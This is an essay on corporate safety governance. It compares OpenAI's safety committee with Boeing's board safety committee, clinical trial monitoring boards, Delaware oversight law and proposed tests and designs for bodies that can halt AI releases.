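Experience in other industries suggests that the information a safety committee receives matters at least as much as its formal power. Boeing's board had had a safety committee for more than four years when a panel blew out of one of the company's aircraft in January 2024. Committees that monitor clinical trials can usually only make recommendations, but those recommendations have ended harmful treatments because the committees see results that the drug's maker does not. Delaware's courts have given directors a strong reason to set up a safety committee but a weaker reason to make it effective.

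### Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee

Boeing's board created its safety committee in August 2019, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The next month, Boeing (2019) announced that the board wanted a new safety organisation inside the company that would report to both senior managers and the committee. OpenAI's safety staff meet its safety committee but, as far as is known, report only to managers.

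Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021), as amended two years before the accident, required at least three members, all independent directors, with expertise in aerospace or safety where possible. The committee oversaw the safety of Boeing's products from design to delivery, and could consult any employee or hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. The chief engineer and the chief aerospace safety officer had to make sure that every meeting covered significant safety events since the previous one. No public document gives OpenAI's committee a comparable right to hire experts or to hear about every serious incident.

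The charter of Boeing's board safety committee did not mention any power to stop production or hold back an aircraft. The committee reported to the full board, which could remove its members at any time. In a summary of its reforms, Boeing wrote that the committee "oversees and ensures" safe design and production, but "ensures" overstates the committee's power, because it had to persuade others to act.

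On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The accident injured eight people and killed nobody. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September to repair rivets, then closed it with four bolts missing. They had not filed the required paperwork, so nobody inspected the plug afterwards.

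The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). It also found that Boeing's safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks, had been inadequate in the two years before the accident. Just before those two years began, the charter had made the committee responsible for overseeing that system's performance.

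A power to stop production might not have prevented this accident, because directors could not have known about four missing bolts that Boeing's inspectors never checked. But the NTSB called problems with Boeing's process for removing parts "repetitive and systemic", and its chairwoman said the deficiencies should have been evident to the company. Directors can learn of a pattern like that before an accident, and a committee with the power to halt a production line could then have done so.

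The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, had already convened an expert panel in March 2023 because Congress required a review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out seven weeks after the accident, which the panel did not investigate. After more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Employees questioned whether they could report problems without retaliation, and people at every level knew little about how Boeing measured safety.

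The panel also looked at executive pay, on which the committee advised. Product safety made up only about 4 percent of the 2022 annual bonus. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

After more than four years of board-level oversight, official reviewers still found serious faults in how Boeing managed safety. This doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since it may have prevented other accidents, and neither the NTSB's announcement nor the panel's executive summary assesses its work.

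Boeing has since given the committee better information. Its *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires members to review the process for submissions to the "Speak Up" reporting portal at least twice a year, and to give safety, quality and manufacturing leaders a chance to speak to them in closed session. The committee's authority is still to review these matters and make recommendations to the board, with no stated power to stop anything.

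### What Delaware law asks of directors

Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware case, directors can be liable if they fail in bad faith to monitor their company. Shareholders who bring these suits on the company's behalf seldom win. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over a 2015 contamination linked to three deaths.

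The Blue Bell shareholder had used a legal right to inspect company records, according to *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Managers had received test reports that found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in some of the company's plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. According to JD Supra, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for hearing about it and no schedule for discussing it. The court held that directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to have a reasonable board-level system for monitoring such risks, in a passage quoted in the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. It also held that Blue Bell's compliance with food safety regulations was not a substitute for such a system.

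Boeing's directors faced the same kind of claim in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes, but let most of the case proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), she concluded that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first 737 MAX crash and that it ignored warning signs between that crash and the next. In both this case and *Marchand*, the judges decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough to continue, not that directors had broken the law. The Boeing case later settled.

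The difference between having a reporting system and having a good one was central to *Marchand*. The lower court dismissed the case because it thought the shareholder was only complaining that Blue Bell's system worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because it saw no board-level system at all. Blue Bell's directors would have had a much better defence if they had formed a food safety committee that met every quarter, even if it had received poor-quality reports and the same three people had died.

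Directors therefore have good legal reasons to form a committee, schedule briefings and keep minutes. The court left them "great discretion" over how to design this oversight, and they can do all of it without asking a difficult question. Directors can also be liable for knowingly ignoring a warning, which gives committee members a reason to follow up on alarming news but may tempt managers to keep their reports bland.

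OpenAI's committee almost certainly counts as a board-level monitoring system for the OpenAI Foundation. It less clearly counts as one for OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors sit on a separate board and have their own duty to monitor the business. The Foundation has no shareholders to sue its directors, so it would mainly be up to the attorneys general to hold them to account. OpenAI Group does have shareholders, and if they sued after a disaster, its directors could point to the committee's work, but a judge might still ask what their own board had discussed.

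### The committees that monitor clinical trials

In many large drug trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug and who a placebo, and the company paying for the trial does not see the results for each group. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians can see those results during the trial and recommends whether it should continue.

The committee usually works under stopping rules that researchers wrote before the trial. Without such rules, repeated checks would make it too easy to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a single test has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect in a drug that does nothing. Testing the data five times as results come in, and stopping at the first positive result, raises that chance to about 14 percent. One common rule, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, allows an early stop only for a difference so large that chance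 alone would produce it less than once in a thousand tests.

In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, believing this would save lives. In 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two of these drugs because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The researchers then stopped giving patients those two drugs.

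| | Boeing's committee | Clinical trial committee | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent directors | Outside doctors and statisticians | Five directors, two of them AI researchers |
| Evidence that managers or sponsors have not seen | Possibly, from staff in private sessions | Interim results for each group | Possibly, from staff in meetings |
| Rules for stopping, set in advance | None in its charter | Usually agreed before the trial | Thresholds bind management; no public rule tells the committee when to order a halt |
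| Power | Recommends action to the board | Recommends action to the sponsor | Can require a delay or halt |

OpenAI's committee has the most formal power of the three, but a trial committee has the best information. A sponsor can reject a trial committee's advice, but it would have to justify continuing the trial to regulators and ethics boards, which are likely to side with the committee because it has seen the data.

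OpenAI could borrow some of this. Before a model finishes training, committee members could write down which test results would lead them to delay its release. They could also ask an outside evaluator to run some of the tests and report to them first. OpenAI could not keep all test results from its own staff, though, because staff need them to fix the model's weaknesses.

The comparison also fails in more basic ways. A drug trial tests whether patients do better with a treatment than without it, and researchers can count the deaths in each group. An AI committee has no placebo group and has to judge harms that may never have happened before. It cannot wait for deaths to accumulate if one misuse of a model could kill thousands of people. Doctors can also stop giving a drug to everyone in a trial, but OpenAI cannot recall a model once someone has stolen its weights.

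### Would OpenAI pass the "Who Can Say No?" test?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test for any company that claims someone can stop its AI systems. The company's answer counts only if it names the person who owns the decision, gives the date the arrangement took effect and provides a number that outsiders can measure. The company must also show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

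OpenAI can give the date. It announced the committee's power on 16 September 2024 and confirmed it to California on 27 October 2025.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' requirement for a named person is harder to meet. They rule out a committee, a function or a title because responsibility can disappear inside a group. OpenAI leaves releases to the chief executive or a delegate, so outsiders cannot be sure who approved a particular model. The power to stop a release belongs to five committee members whose votes are secret. OpenAI could easily name the person who approves each release. Giving one director the power to halt a release would be riskier, because anyone who wanted to launch would have only one person to persuade or replace. Publishing how each committee member voted would make them answerable without that risk.

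Kolter testified that there had been two formal requests for delay, which is the only public number. Rosenbacke and colleagues would learn more from the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them, but Kolter did not give it.

Whether the committee has used a real stop depends on how strictly one reads the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues say it is not enough to "request a delay", and Kolter described the committee's action in almost exactly those terms. OpenAI seems to have held the models back, but no independent observer is known to have confirmed this. The committee could settle part of the question with a drill in which it ordered a halt to a mock launch while an outsider timed the response and looked for ways around the order.

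The possibility of a halt also affects how managers treat smaller requests. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The bank's Swiss regulator had expressed concerns for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest. OpenAI's managers have less reason to answer a data request quickly if they believe the committee would never follow it with an order.

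On a strict reading, OpenAI fails the test, mainly because it has not named the people behind each decision or published figures that anyone can check. The test is only a proposal, and nobody has shown that companies that pass it have fewer accidents. Three of its four proponents disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

### A board that has to say yes

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a much stronger board for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes over AGI development. Congress would give the board its authority, and its members would be technical experts with the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. Any member of the technical staff could trigger an immediate halt to a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people,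 and the board would make the final decision.

The technical staff would have to present a safety case to the board before training resumed. They would also need the board's approval at other checkpoints, including before the main stage of training, internal use and giving the model access to more systems. OpenAI has started to use safety cases too, but has not committed to sending them to its committee.

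Under this proposal, work stops if the board does nothing, whereas at OpenAI, as far as public rules show, it continues. The proposal also requires a supermajority for the most consequential approvals. If approval needed two-thirds of the votes on a committee of five, four members would have to agree, so any two could block a model. Kolter and Christiano could then block one together without the support of the three members who are also directors of the business.

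A company would struggle to copy the whole plan. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, because researchers may be able to train very advanced models before they can write a convincing safety case for them. A single government project would have no domestic rivals to overtake it during a pause, but OpenAI has several, so it might be tempted to accept weaker and weaker safety cases if it adopted the rule. Requiring the committee's approval only to restart work after a serious failure would slow the company much less and would still cover decisions like the one to resume cyber tests in July 2026.

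### Secrecy, lawsuits and the cost of waiting

Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish only a summary of each decision, including who made it and whether anyone challenged it, and leave the evidence with an independent supervisor so that attackers don't learn where a model is weak. In clinical trials, interim results stay secret until the trial ends. An AI company could similarly disclose the reason for a delay after fixing the fault, unless models still in use had the same fault.

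Written records also create legal risk. The shareholder in *Marchand* built the case on Blue Bell's own documents, so a director who writes that a model seems unsafe may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Directors might respond by writing less, but that is also risky, because the minutes that hurt Blue Bell's directors were the ones that did not mention listeria.

Too much personal liability could make directors overcautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such directors to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, so a director who approved a model for good reasons would not be blamed merely because it later caused harm.

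The hardest objection to answer is that holding back a useful model can also harm people. If a model would save 100 lives a week by helping doctors catch mistakes, and the committee delayed it four weeks for more testing, 400 people would die whom the model would have saved. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people by more than 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities that precisely, so careful directors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

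Clinical trial committees consider the harm of withholding a drug as well as the harm it might cause. They can recommend ending a trial early if the drug clearly works, so that patients on placebo can have it too. OpenAI's committee has no known duty to ask whether a delay has gone on too long, although the rule that directors consider only the mission allows it to. If a rival releases a similar model during a four-week delay, patients lose less from OpenAI's delay, but the public also gains less safety.
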